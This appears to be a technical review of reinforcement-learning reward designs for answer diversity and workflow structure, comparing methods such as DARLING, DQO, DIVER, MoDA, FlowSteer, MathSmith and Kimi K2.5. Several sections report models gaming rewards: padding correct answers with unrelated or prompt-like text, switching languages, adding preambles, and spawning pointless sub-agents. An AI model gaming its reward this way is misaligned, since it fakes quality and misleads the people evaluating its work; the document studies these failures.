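In the headline comparison, DARLING's win rate is 6.4 points higher than GRPO's. But DARLING also stops dividing by the standard deviation, and that change alone raised GRPO's win rate by 3.8 points. When both methods treated the division the same way, the diversity factor added 2.6 to 2.9 points. The factor had a much larger effect on variety, especially without the division, where the number of distinct answers more than doubled. Li and colleagues explain that the division magnifies small differences in a noisy quality score, which agrees with the algebra for small bonuses.

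With a 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING's win rate was 80.4%, against 73.3% for GRPO, and it gave 4.26 distinct answers instead of 2.31.

The case for multiplying the two scores instead of adding them is weaker. When Li and colleagues normalised the scores and added them, the eight-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 53.2% and gave 5.23 distinct answers, only slightly worse than with multiplication. On ArenaHard, another benchmark with a judge model, adding was slightly better for creative writing (69.2% against 68.8%) and hard prompts (32.7% against 31.1%). Plain GRPO did best on the hard prompts, with 33.9%. The ArenaHard differences are all small compared with the reported uncertainty. Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't need a weight for each reward.

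On competition mathematics, the four-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING scored 26.9% on pass@1, 3.5 points above GRPO, and 61.0% on pass@128, 7.6 points above GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 on pass@128. Because DARLING multiplies the correctness reward by the diversity score, a wrong answer earns zero however unusual it is.

The gate didn't stop the model from exploiting a superficial diversity measure. Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. In the mathematics experiment, this lowered pass@1 to 22.5%, below plain GRPO. The model often switched to another language or wrote remarks about how hard the problem was, which made its wording unusual without changing its method. In conversation, training with the same measure nearly matched DARLING's quality but produced only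 3.59 distinct answers.

### Text added after the correct answer

Chen and colleagues found a similar exploit when they trained DQO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model solved the problem, wrote the answer after the required marker, and then added unrelated text. In one example, it correctly counted a girl's coins, then added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text couldn't affect the answer check, but it changed the embedding of the whole response, which increased the diversity bonus.

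They then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would receive less reward. The model adapted by adding text that resembled the prompt. After correctly totaling Bobby's lunch and work breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The similarity weight could penalize a change of subject, but it didn't measure whether the extra text helped answer the question.

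The remedy that worked was to replace the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response. Chen and colleagues report that this eliminated the trick, although they give examples of it but don't say how often it occurred. However, a reward model can misjudge an answer that a simple program could check exactly. Measuring diversity only up to the final answer would block this trick and keep the exact check, but the model could still pad its reasoning before the answer.

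With the reward model in place, DQO solved 76.3% of the arithmetic problems on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% for GRPO. Given ten attempts, DQO solved 91.2% and GRPO 87.9%, a useful gain in variety with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising the diversity weight α from 1 to 5 improved DQO's results to 77.7% on the first attempt and 93.3% within ten.

A larger weight was less helpful on Dolly, a set of general instructions, where the reward model scored response quality. DQO scored 5.92 when the weight α was 1 and 5.42 when it was 2, while ordinary training scored 5.65. These differences are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues also report a score of 6.56 for what appear to be the same settings as the 5.92. When they multiplied the identity matrix by 0.1, which penalizes duplicates more harshly, diversity rose sharply and quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

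### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Hu and colleagues designed their method, DIVER, to prevent such tricks by limiting when the model can earn the bonus and how large it can be. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r'=r+\lambda\,r\,\min(d,\sigma)$$

where d is the diversity score, σ is its upper limit, and λ is a weight that falls during training. The diversity score is based on the overlap of formulas, the overlap of wording, or both.

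One study compared four rules for awarding the bonus. When all answers or only wrong answers could earn it, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell severely. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor, so length wasn't the only problem. There are usually many more wrong answers than correct ones, so a bonus for unusual wrong answers is easy to earn. Only the rule that limited the bonus to correct answers avoided these problems. The comparison is good evidence for that rule, but it doesn't test the upper limit or the falling weight.

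The table gives average scores for a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. The GRPO baseline uses a looser clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy-RL is meant to keep the model's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable.

| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with looser clipping | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-RL | 41.8 | 56.0 |
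| DIVER, wording | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, formulas | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

DIVER also beat the GRPO baseline in mathematics on three other models, by 1.5 to 1.7 points, which makes the gain more convincing. Its advantage when models get many attempts at each problem is less certain. On AIME 2025, it solved 50.0% of the problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 points more than Entropy-RL, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems.

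Another experiment suggests that varied solutions help training even without a bonus. Hu and colleagues sorted GRPO's sampled solutions into high-diversity and low-diversity sets and trained a separate model on each. The high-diversity model scored 1.8 points higher in mathematics and 2.6 points on the other tests. However, sorting by diversity may also have selected for other properties, such as length.

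They describe the bonus as potential-based shaping and claim that it doesn't change which policies are optimal, but their proof contains the same mistake as the proof for Zhang, Li and colleagues' reasoning bonus. The gate provides the protection instead.

### A quality gate for open-ended writing

A story can't pass or fail a simple check of correctness, so a gate for creative writing has to rely on a learned quality score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes such a gate in MoDA, a method from September 2026. For each prompt, the system first scores five answers from the original model. A new answer can earn a diversity bonus only if its quality score is at least

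$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where the terms on the right are the minimum, maximum and mean of the five scores. For example, if the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. The standard is therefore lower for prompts that the original model handles badly.

Each answer's bonus is its distance from the nearest other answer, so two near-duplicates receive almost no bonus even if they are far from the rest. The system explicitly penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language and formatting errors. It also generates the six answers in a group under different numbered roles, with instructions such as "You are role 3". Users can leave out the role to get a single ordinary answer.

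The researchers compared the gate with simpler rewards. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but the model's accuracy on general tests was the lowest and collapsed when it used the roles. They also tried rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, with diversity weighted at 1, 10 or 100. A weight of 1 increased variety only modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it substantially but reduced accuracy when the model used the roles. These results support the gate, although a weight between 1 and 10 might have done better than the three they tested.

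MoDA raised the average embedding diversity of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its written reasoning turned off, from 0.164 to 0.419 across four sets of open-ended prompts. Diversity as scored by a separately trained classifier rose much less, from 0.427 to 0.482. The larger improvement was on a measure similar to the one used in training.

Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two of the tests account for more than four fifths of the gain. On one of them, TruthfulQA, the original model scored only 22.2% with reasoning off and 64.9% with it on. When the researchers trained and tested the model with reasoning on, MoDA raised the average only from 75.8% to 76.8%. It's safer to conclude that the method preserved general ability than that variety made the model much more capable. With reasoning on, the model's quality score on NoveltyBench also fell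 from 4.90 to 3.39, so the gate didn't protect quality in every setting.

Reward gaming also persisted. GLM-4, a nine-billion-parameter model, learned to begin answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalise. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30. The original model had scored 4.14, so the preambles explain only about 40% of the loss.

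Answers can also be less varied than they look. The original Qwen3 model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. MoDA named six different books, but four had "night" in the title.

### What happened when other teams retrained DARLING

Later papers used DARLING as a baseline and found smaller benefits. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used DARLING to train a Qwen3 model of the same size and sampled 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. The paper also tested a reward that multiplies quality by average embedding distance.

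| Training | Quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 |
| Quality times embedding distance | 87.5 | 37.1 |

In Albalak and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3, DARLING improved quality but had little effect on variety. This partly agrees with Li and colleagues' results, in which the smaller Llama model also gave barely more distinct answers after training with DARLING than before (5.49 against 5.28). There, DARLING mainly prevented the large loss of distinct answers that occurred under plain GRPO. Albalak and colleagues didn't test GRPO with quality as the only reward, so their results can't show whether DARLING prevented a similar loss in Qwen3.

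The MoDA researchers also retrained DARLING on that model. When they took prompts from the source Li and colleagues used, average embedding diversity rose from 0.164 to 0.229 and accuracy on general tests hardly changed. With the prompts used for MoDA, diversity rose to 0.312 but accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. The choice of training prompts can therefore matter as much as the reward formula.

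The reward based on embedding distance doubled the number of distinct answers but somewhat lowered their quality, and the answers became terse. Albalak and colleagues tested whether larger groups would remove this trade-off, using a version that also rewarded distance from the original model's answers. Increasing the group from 8 to 64 lowered quality from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers from 33.4 to 24.5. More samples gave the model more chances to find unusual answers but didn't make the reward a better measure of which ones were useful.

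Albalak and colleagues propose training a second model to write a hint for each answer, while the answering model stays unchanged. With the same additional reward, this gave 45.3 distinct answers and a quality score of 85.7. The system has to generate a new hint for every answer, so part of the gain requires extra computation.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over many possible next tokens instead of concentrating it on one. The bonus is easy to compute because it doesn't require comparing answers, but different tokens don't necessarily express different ideas.

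Chen and colleagues compared DQO with an entropy bonus from earlier work, which they gave the same weight of 0.01 on both tasks.

| Task and training | First attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GRPO | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Arithmetic, entropy bonus | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Arithmetic, DQO | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, ordinary training | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Instructions, entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 |
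| Instructions, DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 |

The entropy bonus did slightly better than DQO on arithmetic but clearly harmed performance on general instructions. Its responses to instructions had the most varied wording of any method, but even the best of ten responses was worse than with ordinary training. A smaller weight on the bonus might have reduced the harm. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that found simple entropy regularisation hard to use well.

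Hu and colleagues' training curves help explain why entropy is an unreliable target. Under Entropy-RL, the diversity of whole solutions declined during training, even though the method is designed to maintain entropy. Solutions stayed varied under GRPO with looser clipping, but entropy rose late in training to a level Hu and colleagues considered a problem. Randomness in single tokens and variety among complete solutions can therefore change in opposite directions.

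### Keeping variety without a bonus

Other methods change how training treats good answers, without adding a diversity score. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train the model towards a target in which an answer's probability depends on its reward:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π_ref is the original model and β controls how strongly the reward counts. Two equally good answers of the same length keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, so a small early lead shouldn't grow until one answer takes over. But the target also keeps rare methods rare. A method that accounted for 1% of the correct answers before training would still account for about 1% afterwards.

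This target is also the optimum of ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty, apart from an adjustment for length. FlowRL mainly changes the strength of that penalty and how training approaches the optimum. Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improves on GRPO by an average of 10.0% on six mathematics benchmarks and gets consistently better results on programming.

ModeBench tested the KL penalty directly on a half-billion-parameter model. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but reduced the success rate over eight attempts. It then tested replay, which stores one correct example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on all the stored examples equally, no matter how often the model found each solution.

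When replay was added to MaxRL, another reinforcement learning method, average pass@8 across the five kinds of task was 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as large. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the extra training on correct examples. To isolate the effect of equal weights, the researchers compared them with weights based on how often the model had found each solution. Equal weights preserved more variety, including about 0.6 more solutions per graph-colouring problem, but average accuracy was similar.

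The KL penalty still did better than replay in Python and in a task about choosing ingredients, where the original model already used many solutions. Replay can preserve only solutions the model finds. It also needs a program that can tell solutions apart, which is rarely available for creative writing.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the extra solutions were useful. They took eight answers from each model and changed the task so that one option, such as an ingredient or a colour, was no longer allowed. In all five kinds of task, the models trained with replay were more likely to have produced an answer that still worked.

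## Experiments on complexity and structure rewards

A model that builds workflows may learn that a very small one is often good enough. In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two such shortcuts: stopping too early and building an oversimplified graph. They also retrained Workflow-R1, an earlier system whose model can answer a question itself instead of adding another step, and found that it tended to answer too soon on complex tasks. Models that write practice problems for other models can take a similar shortcut by writing easy problems, because these can be just as well formed as hard ones.

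Designers respond by rewarding a visible sign of structure or difficulty, such as a loop in the workflow or a long solution. These signs are easy to measure, but a model can often produce them without improving the output.

### FlowSteer's four checks

FlowSteer trains an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to build a workflow for answering a question, one edit at a time. In each round, the model can add, delete or change a step, write a step's prompt, or insert a branch, a loop or a block of parallel steps. A program checks the edit, runs the workflow so far and returns the results. A separate model, the executor, carries out the steps and produces the answer.

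The reward includes a structural score S between 0 and 1, based on four checks. The workflow should contain a step that tests or reviews the answer, end with a formatting step, use at least three distinct operators, and include at least one branch, loop or parallel block. The full reward is

$$R=-1+S+\mathbb{1}[S=1]\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where the last term adds the reward for a correct answer only if S is 1. A score based on the size of a syntax tree, one possible reading of FlowReasoner's complexity term, can keep rising as a program grows. FlowSteer's score stops at 1, so padding a workflow that already passes every check earns nothing.

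The paper doesn't give the weight of each check. If each is worth a quarter and a correct answer is worth 1, four workflows for the date task would earn these rewards:

| Workflow | S | Answer | Reward | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that writes the program | 0 | Correct | −1 | 0 |
| Four operators in a plain sequence, passing three checks | 0.75 | Correct | −0.25 | 0.75 |
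| Passes all four checks | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passes all four checks | 1 | Correct | 1 | 1 |

This gate works in the opposite direction from the gates on diversity bonuses. In DIVER, an answer must be correct to earn the bonus for variety, while in FlowSteer, a workflow must have the right structure to earn the reward for a correct answer. A plain sequence that is always right earns −0.25, and a fully structured workflow that is always wrong earns 0, so the plain sequence scores lower however accurate it is. If the four workflows in the table formed one group, GRPO would give them advantages of −1.31, −0.26, +0.09 and +1.49. Training would slightly encourage the wrong answer in the third row and discourage the correct one in the second.

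The −1 in the formula matters less than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant. They argue that the −1 makes the reward negative for every workflow that fails a check, so training suppresses such workflows. But if four workflows have structural scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 even though all four rewards are negative. This helps early in training, because it leads the model towards passing all the checks one at a time. If all four workflows score 0.5, every advantage is zero, even when some of the answers are correct.

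### What the ablation supports

Zhang and colleagues trained one version without the structural reward and another without the gate. They tested each version on 128 problems from each of eleven benchmarks and on all 30 problems from AIME 2025, with one attempt per problem. The last column below shows the average score on ten of the twelve benchmarks, excluding the question-answering sets HotPotQA and TriviaQA.

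| Version | MATH | AIME 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.25% | 26.67% | 71.1% |
| Without the gate | 74.21% | 23.33% | 65.9% |
| Without the structural reward | 70.31% | 16.67% | 64.2% |

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The full method's score on MATH has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Removing the structural reward lowered the score by 14 problems, or 10.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is 5.3 points if the two results are treated as independent. The drop is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Removing the gate lowered the score by nine problems, or 7.0 points, with a standard error of 5.2. All versions attempted the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could be more precise, but it would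 require more data than the published totals.

The AIME results provide very little evidence about the effects of the gate or the structural reward. The full method solved eight problems, the version without the gate solved seven, and the version without the structural reward solved five. The difference between eight and five problems is ten percentage points, with a standard error of 10.6 points.

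The average over ten benchmarks is more convincing. It fell by 6.9 points without the structural reward, and the standard error from the choice of test problems is only about 1.9 points. But that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars.

Another of their experiments suggests that this variation could be large. When they removed only the check for a branch, loop or parallel block and kept the other three, average accuracy over all twelve benchmarks fell from 72.37% to 64.21%. On the ten benchmarks in the table, this version averaged 62.5%, below the version with no structural reward.

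The oddest result is on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, where removing just one of the four checks lowered accuracy from 78.12% to 58.59%, but removing all four lowered it only to 75.00%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the model trained with three checks scored 36.72%, compared with 49.22% for the same system without reinforcement learning. Large variation in accuracy between training runs seems a more likely explanation than three checks being worse than none. If so, the 6.9-point loss could also be partly due to chance.

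Zhang and colleagues argue that FlowSteer's ability to design workflows doesn't come from the control-structure check, because the three-check version still beat a single fixed workflow used for every problem. But the fixed workflow averaged 63.08%, and the three-check version beat it by 1.1 points, which is less than the sampling error.

It is also unclear how simple the ablated models' workflows could have been. FlowSteer's software prevents the model from finishing until the workflow has enough operators and a checking step, and on some tasks it also requires a branch, loop or parallel block. The prompt includes an instruction to end with a formatting step. If these rules still applied without the structural reward, the model couldn't have built trivial workflows, and the drop in accuracy would need another explanation.

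### How much structure the trained model builds

The structural score is capped at 1, so a trained model should build just enough to pass the checks and add more only when it improves the answers. Zhang and colleagues show four workflows from the trained model, all of which led to correct answers.

| Task | Workflow | Distinct operators | Check it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem about coins | Plan, program, verify, format | 4 | Branch, loop or parallel block |
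| Question about several passages | Decompose, three parallel reasoning steps, verify, aggregate | 4 | Final formatting step |
| Competitive programming | Plan, program, test, then two conditional repairs | 3 | Final formatting step |
| Simple question | Reason, review, format | 3 | Branch, loop or parallel block |

Each workflow fails exactly one of the four checks, so under the formula as printed, none would have received the reward for its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that the reward isn't applied once the model is trained, but that doesn't explain the failed checks, because the model keeps what it learned in training.

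The gate may be looser in practice than the formula implies. The paper says the structural score is capped at 1, which would be necessary only if the four parts could add up to more than 1. In that case, three checks might be enough. The software also requires a branch, loop or parallel block only for some tasks. The reward might follow the same rule, which would explain the first and last examples but not the other two.

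The number of rounds gives broader evidence than these selected examples. Adding an operator takes two rounds, one to insert it and one to write its prompt, and finishing takes one more, so a plain sequence of three operators takes seven rounds. On five of the twelve benchmarks, including SQuAD v2 and HumanEval, the model averaged between 6.8 and 7.2 rounds. It averaged 9.5 on MATH, 12.4 on AIME and 15.6 on APPS, a set of competitive programming problems. This suggests that the model stays close to the three-operator minimum on easier tasks and uses more operators on harder ones. But rounds are only a rough guide to size, because deletions and repairs also use them.

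The reward may not be the only cause of this adjustment. In the printed logs, the feedback often includes a suggestion for the next edit. For the simple question, the suggestions were to add a review step, then a formatting step, then finish. For the programming task, the suggestion after a test failed was the conditional repair. A model that followed such suggestions would build more structure on harder tasks even without a structural reward. Zhang and colleagues print no workflows from the ablated models, which would have been the most direct evidence that the reward prevents oversimplification.

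### Whether the extra structure is worth its cost

Rewarding structure makes sense only if structured workflows do better than simpler uses of the same compute. FlowSteer's main comparison doesn't test this because it doesn't match compute. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, its workflows scored 81.25% on MATH, compared with 60.94% for GPT-4o-mini alone, but they averaged 13.6 API calls per problem. On GSM8K, they averaged 12 calls and solved four more of the 128 problems than the model did alone.

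A fairer baseline would let the single model make about as many attempts and choose its most common answer. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, from October 2026, cites earlier work in which this voting accounted for most of the gains attributed to debates between agents.

Its own comparison at equal compute used 200 questions about documents from each of two datasets. Workflows trailed a single agent by 7.5 and 5 points, but the standard error of each difference is about five points, so the results are better evidence that the workflows failed to help than that they did harm. The comparison also used an untrained model with eight billion parameters, and a better workflow designer might have improved the results.

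The workflows' large advantage on harder tasks depends on how the researchers made those tasks harder. Their software uses fixed rules, without a model, to combine three or five questions about one document, combine questions about different documents, or hide the relevant document among decoys. The evidence can then exceed what a single agent can use effectively at once. Across 44 test sets built this way, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 30.75% as a single agent with tools and 47.50% as an untrained workflow with the same compute budget.

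These combined tasks are probably easier for workflows than most hard problems are, because a workflow can split the bundle and give each question to a separate agent, which largely restores the original questions. Tasks whose parts depend on one another would be a stronger test. The researchers say their first result on hardened data proves that the ranking can reverse but doesn't show how often it does.

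FlowSteer's rule of at least three distinct operators may do little harm on hard problems, but when one call can answer the question, the extra steps use compute and give the executor more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* rewards validity, a different structural property. Its workflow designer earns this reward if the workflow is a well-formed graph made of components that exist, and it earns no more for a larger graph. The next table shows how much each part of the reward raised a four-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy above its untrained level of 32.09%.

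| Reward | Gain with GRPO | Gain with DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 0.07 points | 0.80 points |
| Adding validity | 2.14 points | 3.09 points |
| Adding a penalty for failed steps | 2.83 points | 3.84 points |

The validity reward made the largest difference with both training methods, which suggests that a structural reward can help without favouring complexity. The gains are small, but they are somewhat more believable because the rewards ranked in the same order with both methods.

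The penalty for failed steps could encourage padding. It equals the share of the designer's own steps that caused a failure. If one of two steps fails, the penalty is 1/2. If the designer adds eight trivial steps that always succeed, the penalty falls to 1/10, although the workflow still fails in the same place. This incentive depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted, and the risk that an added step fails weakens it. Counting failures without dividing by the number of steps would remove the incentive, but the designer would then risk a larger penalty by building a larger workflow.

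### Length as a sign of difficulty

Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *MathSmith*, reward length indirectly. They train an eight-billion-parameter model to write difficult mathematics problems from five randomly chosen concepts. The model writes an outline of how it constructs the problem, followed by the problem itself. A 30-billion-parameter model then tries to solve the problem five times, and the problem writer earns more when the solver's reasoning is longer. The full reward is

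$$r=0.7f+0.3s+0.7\,\frac{\bar\ell}{T_{\max}}+0.3c$$

Here f is 1 if the output contains both an outline and a problem, and s depends on the number of steps in the outline. The average length of the solver's reasoning is ℓ̄, and T_max is the maximum length allowed. The consistency term c is 1 if more than half of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise.

Zhan and colleagues reason that harder problems tend to need longer solutions. The problem writer can lengthen the solver's reasoning only indirectly, by writing a problem that makes the solver ramble. Such a problem might involve tedious arithmetic, leave out a condition or contradict itself.

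The consistency term makes defective problems less rewarding, but it doesn't always outweigh the reward for length. Suppose the solver reaches the limit in all five attempts at a contradictory problem, with no majority answer. The last two terms give that problem 0.7. A sound problem with a majority answer gets 0.3 for consistency, so it scores higher than the contradictory one only if the solver's average reasoning is longer than 57% of the limit.

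The consistency term may have more influence than its weight suggests, because the problem writer trains with GRPO, in which rewards that vary more have more effect. Consistency jumps between 0 and 1, while the average lengths within a group may be fairly similar.

Zhan and colleagues compared problem writers trained with and without the consistency term, plus one trained only to imitate examples from GPT-4o. They generated 50,000 problems with each writer and trained an eight-billion-parameter student model on each set. A problem counts as usable if it has the right format and the solver reaches a valid answer.

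| Problem writer | Usable problems | Student on two easier tests | Student on three hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.50% | 87.7% | 30.3% |
| Length, without consistency | 84.92% | 89.25% | 36.6% |
| Length and consistency | 95.38% | 88.65% | 36.6% |

Adding the consistency term cut the share of unusable problems from about 15% to 5% but didn't improve the student's accuracy. Its main benefit is therefore that the system wastes less compute on writing and solving unusable problems.

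The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding length. Both reinforcement learning versions were also rewarded for format and the number of outline steps, and those rewards alone might have improved the problems. A version trained with every reward except length would help show whether they did.

The improvement on hard tests is also less certain than the averages suggest. The student's average score rose 4.0 points from 32.6%, its score before training on any of these problems. The average gives equal weight to OlympiadBench and each of two 30-problem AIME tests. The student solved one more problem on the first AIME test and two more on the second, and those three problems account for more than four fifths of the gain. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 53.1%.

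Zhan and colleagues also show that MathSmith's problems elicit longer reasoning than those in the other datasets they compared. This confirms that training increased the quantity it rewarded, but it isn't independent evidence of difficulty. The two rewards together favour problems that take a long time to solve but usually lead to the same answer. Both deep problems with clear solutions and long routine calculations fit that description. The solver's error rate against verified answers, or ratings from mathematicians, would help tell them apart.

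On OlympiadBench, student models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did slightly worse when trained on MathSmith's problems than on those from competing methods, while larger student models did better. Zhan and colleagues think the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn from such complex problems.

### Rewarding a set amount

A reward for length is riskier when it applies to the trained model's own output, as the padded solutions in Gao, Xu and colleagues' process-reward experiment showed. MathSmith avoids this with its reward for the outline, which peaks at a fixed number of steps. If N is the number of steps,

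$$s=\begin{cases}N/5 & N\le 5\\ \max\!\left(1-\dfrac{N-5}{5},\,0\right) & N>5\end{cases}$$

An outline with three steps scores 0.6, one with five scores 1, and one with eight scores 0.4. Outlines with ten or more steps score zero, so the model can't keep raising its score by adding steps.

The path-count reward that Du and colleagues use for their sketching agent also favors a target number of strokes rather than as many as possible. Extra or missing strokes can both move a sketch further from the reference count. This target suits the task better than MathSmith's because it changes with the drawing. MathSmith's target is five outline steps for every problem, because its prompt specifies five.

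A target controls how much structure a model produces, but not whether that structure is useful. A model can reach a target of five steps by splitting one step into several, or match a stroke count with badly placed strokes. Du and colleagues limit this risk by basing most of the reward on visual similarity. Most workflow tasks have no reference design to set a target, and many different workflows may solve the same task. A designer could use the smallest known successful workflow as the reference, but would first have to find one for each training task.

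## What companies report from training large models

Most of the controlled experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Companies that train much larger models also publish accounts of their reward design, which describe the problems that arise at that scale and on more realistic tasks. But these accounts rarely include a second training run with one reward term removed, so they seldom show how much that term contributed.

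*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most relevant of these accounts because it describes a reward for structure. The model has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. It can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts, creates a sub-agent for each, runs them in parallel and combines their results.

### Rewarding the use of sub-agents

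Moonshot trains the orchestrator with the reward

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here r_perf scores the solution, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish depends on how many of them complete their subtasks. The orchestrator works over many rounds, but in the published training objective each trajectory gets one combined reward, so all its tokens share the same advantage.

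Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their output like any other tool's output. Moonshot chose this because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs.

The parallel term addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing all the work itself. Suppose that early in training, the model succeeds in 40% of attempts to compile a table of facts about 40 companies when it works alone, but only 20% when it divides the work, because it writes poor instructions for its sub-agents. With the task reward alone, training would make the model divide the work less often before it had learned to do so well. An extra 0.3 for creating sub-agents raises the average reward for dividing the work to 0.5, against 0.4 for working alone, so the model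 keeps dividing the work and can improve at it.

The orchestrator can exploit that bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finishing term is supposed to prevent this by rewarding completed subtasks.

A reward for the completion rate seems better suited to preventing impossible subtasks than pointless ones, since ten sub-agents that each look up today's date would all finish. It could also discourage the orchestrator from delegating hard subtasks, which are more likely to fail. How serious this is depends on the exact formulas for the two reward terms, which *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give.

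Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when sub-agents run side by side:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

The step count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which then take 5, 6, 6 and 20 steps, the count is 21. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 10 steps reduces the count to 11. Adding ten useless one-step sub-agents to the original four leaves the count at 21, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises them.

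### Why the weights fall to zero

Moonshot gradually reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the final policy is optimised for the task itself. While λ₁ is positive, an orchestrator can get a higher reward for a worse solution that uses more sub-agents, just as a complexity bonus can favour the worse of two programs. Potential-based shaping can also limit a bonus's lasting influence, but Moonshot wants the bonus to change behaviour temporarily.

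A bonus fades out more smoothly in this system than it would under standard GRPO. Moonshot's objective subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus's effect shrinks in proportion to its weight. Dividing would cancel the weight in groups where every attempt fails, and the bonus would keep its full strength in those groups until its weight was almost exactly zero.

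A model may keep habits it learned from the bonus after the bonus is removed. For example, if an orchestrator has learned to create a few unnecessary sub-agents, neither the task reward nor the limit on critical steps penalizes them unless they harm the answer or lengthen the slowest branch. Moonshot doesn't publish the schedule for the bonus weights, so it is unclear how much training followed after they reached zero.

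The same report describes another temporary reward term, which encourages shorter answers. Moonshot had found that models trained under a rigid token limit often failed to use a larger one later, and kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems. Its solution, Toggle, switches the limit on and off every few training steps. While the limit is on, a correct answer that exceeds it loses its reward only if the model's average accuracy on that problem is already above a threshold.

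Suppose the model answers such a problem eight times, giving four short correct answers, two long correct answers and two wrong ones. With the limit on, the short correct answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the other four get −0.5, so training discourages a long correct answer as strongly as a wrong one. With the limit off, all six correct answers get +0.25 and the wrong ones get −0.75. When Moonshot applied Toggle to an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, output length fell by 25% to 30% on average with little effect on accuracy. The test didn't include a version with the limit always on, so it can't show whether the switching itself helped.

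### What the swarm results can be credited to

Moonshot used three benchmarks to compare K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing sub-agents. BrowseComp tests multi-step web research, and WideSearch tests collecting many facts at once. Moonshot designed the third benchmark itself, with tasks that favour parallel work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
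| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the version with sub-agents also took at most a third of the time to reach a given accuracy, and sometimes less than a quarter. These figures are for elapsed time, and total computation may have fallen much less or even risen.

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp depends heavily on the baseline. A single agent can fill its context window during a long search, and Moonshot then counts the task as a failure. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the gain from sub-agents to 3.5 points. Sub-agents still have a practical advantage, since each keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant information.

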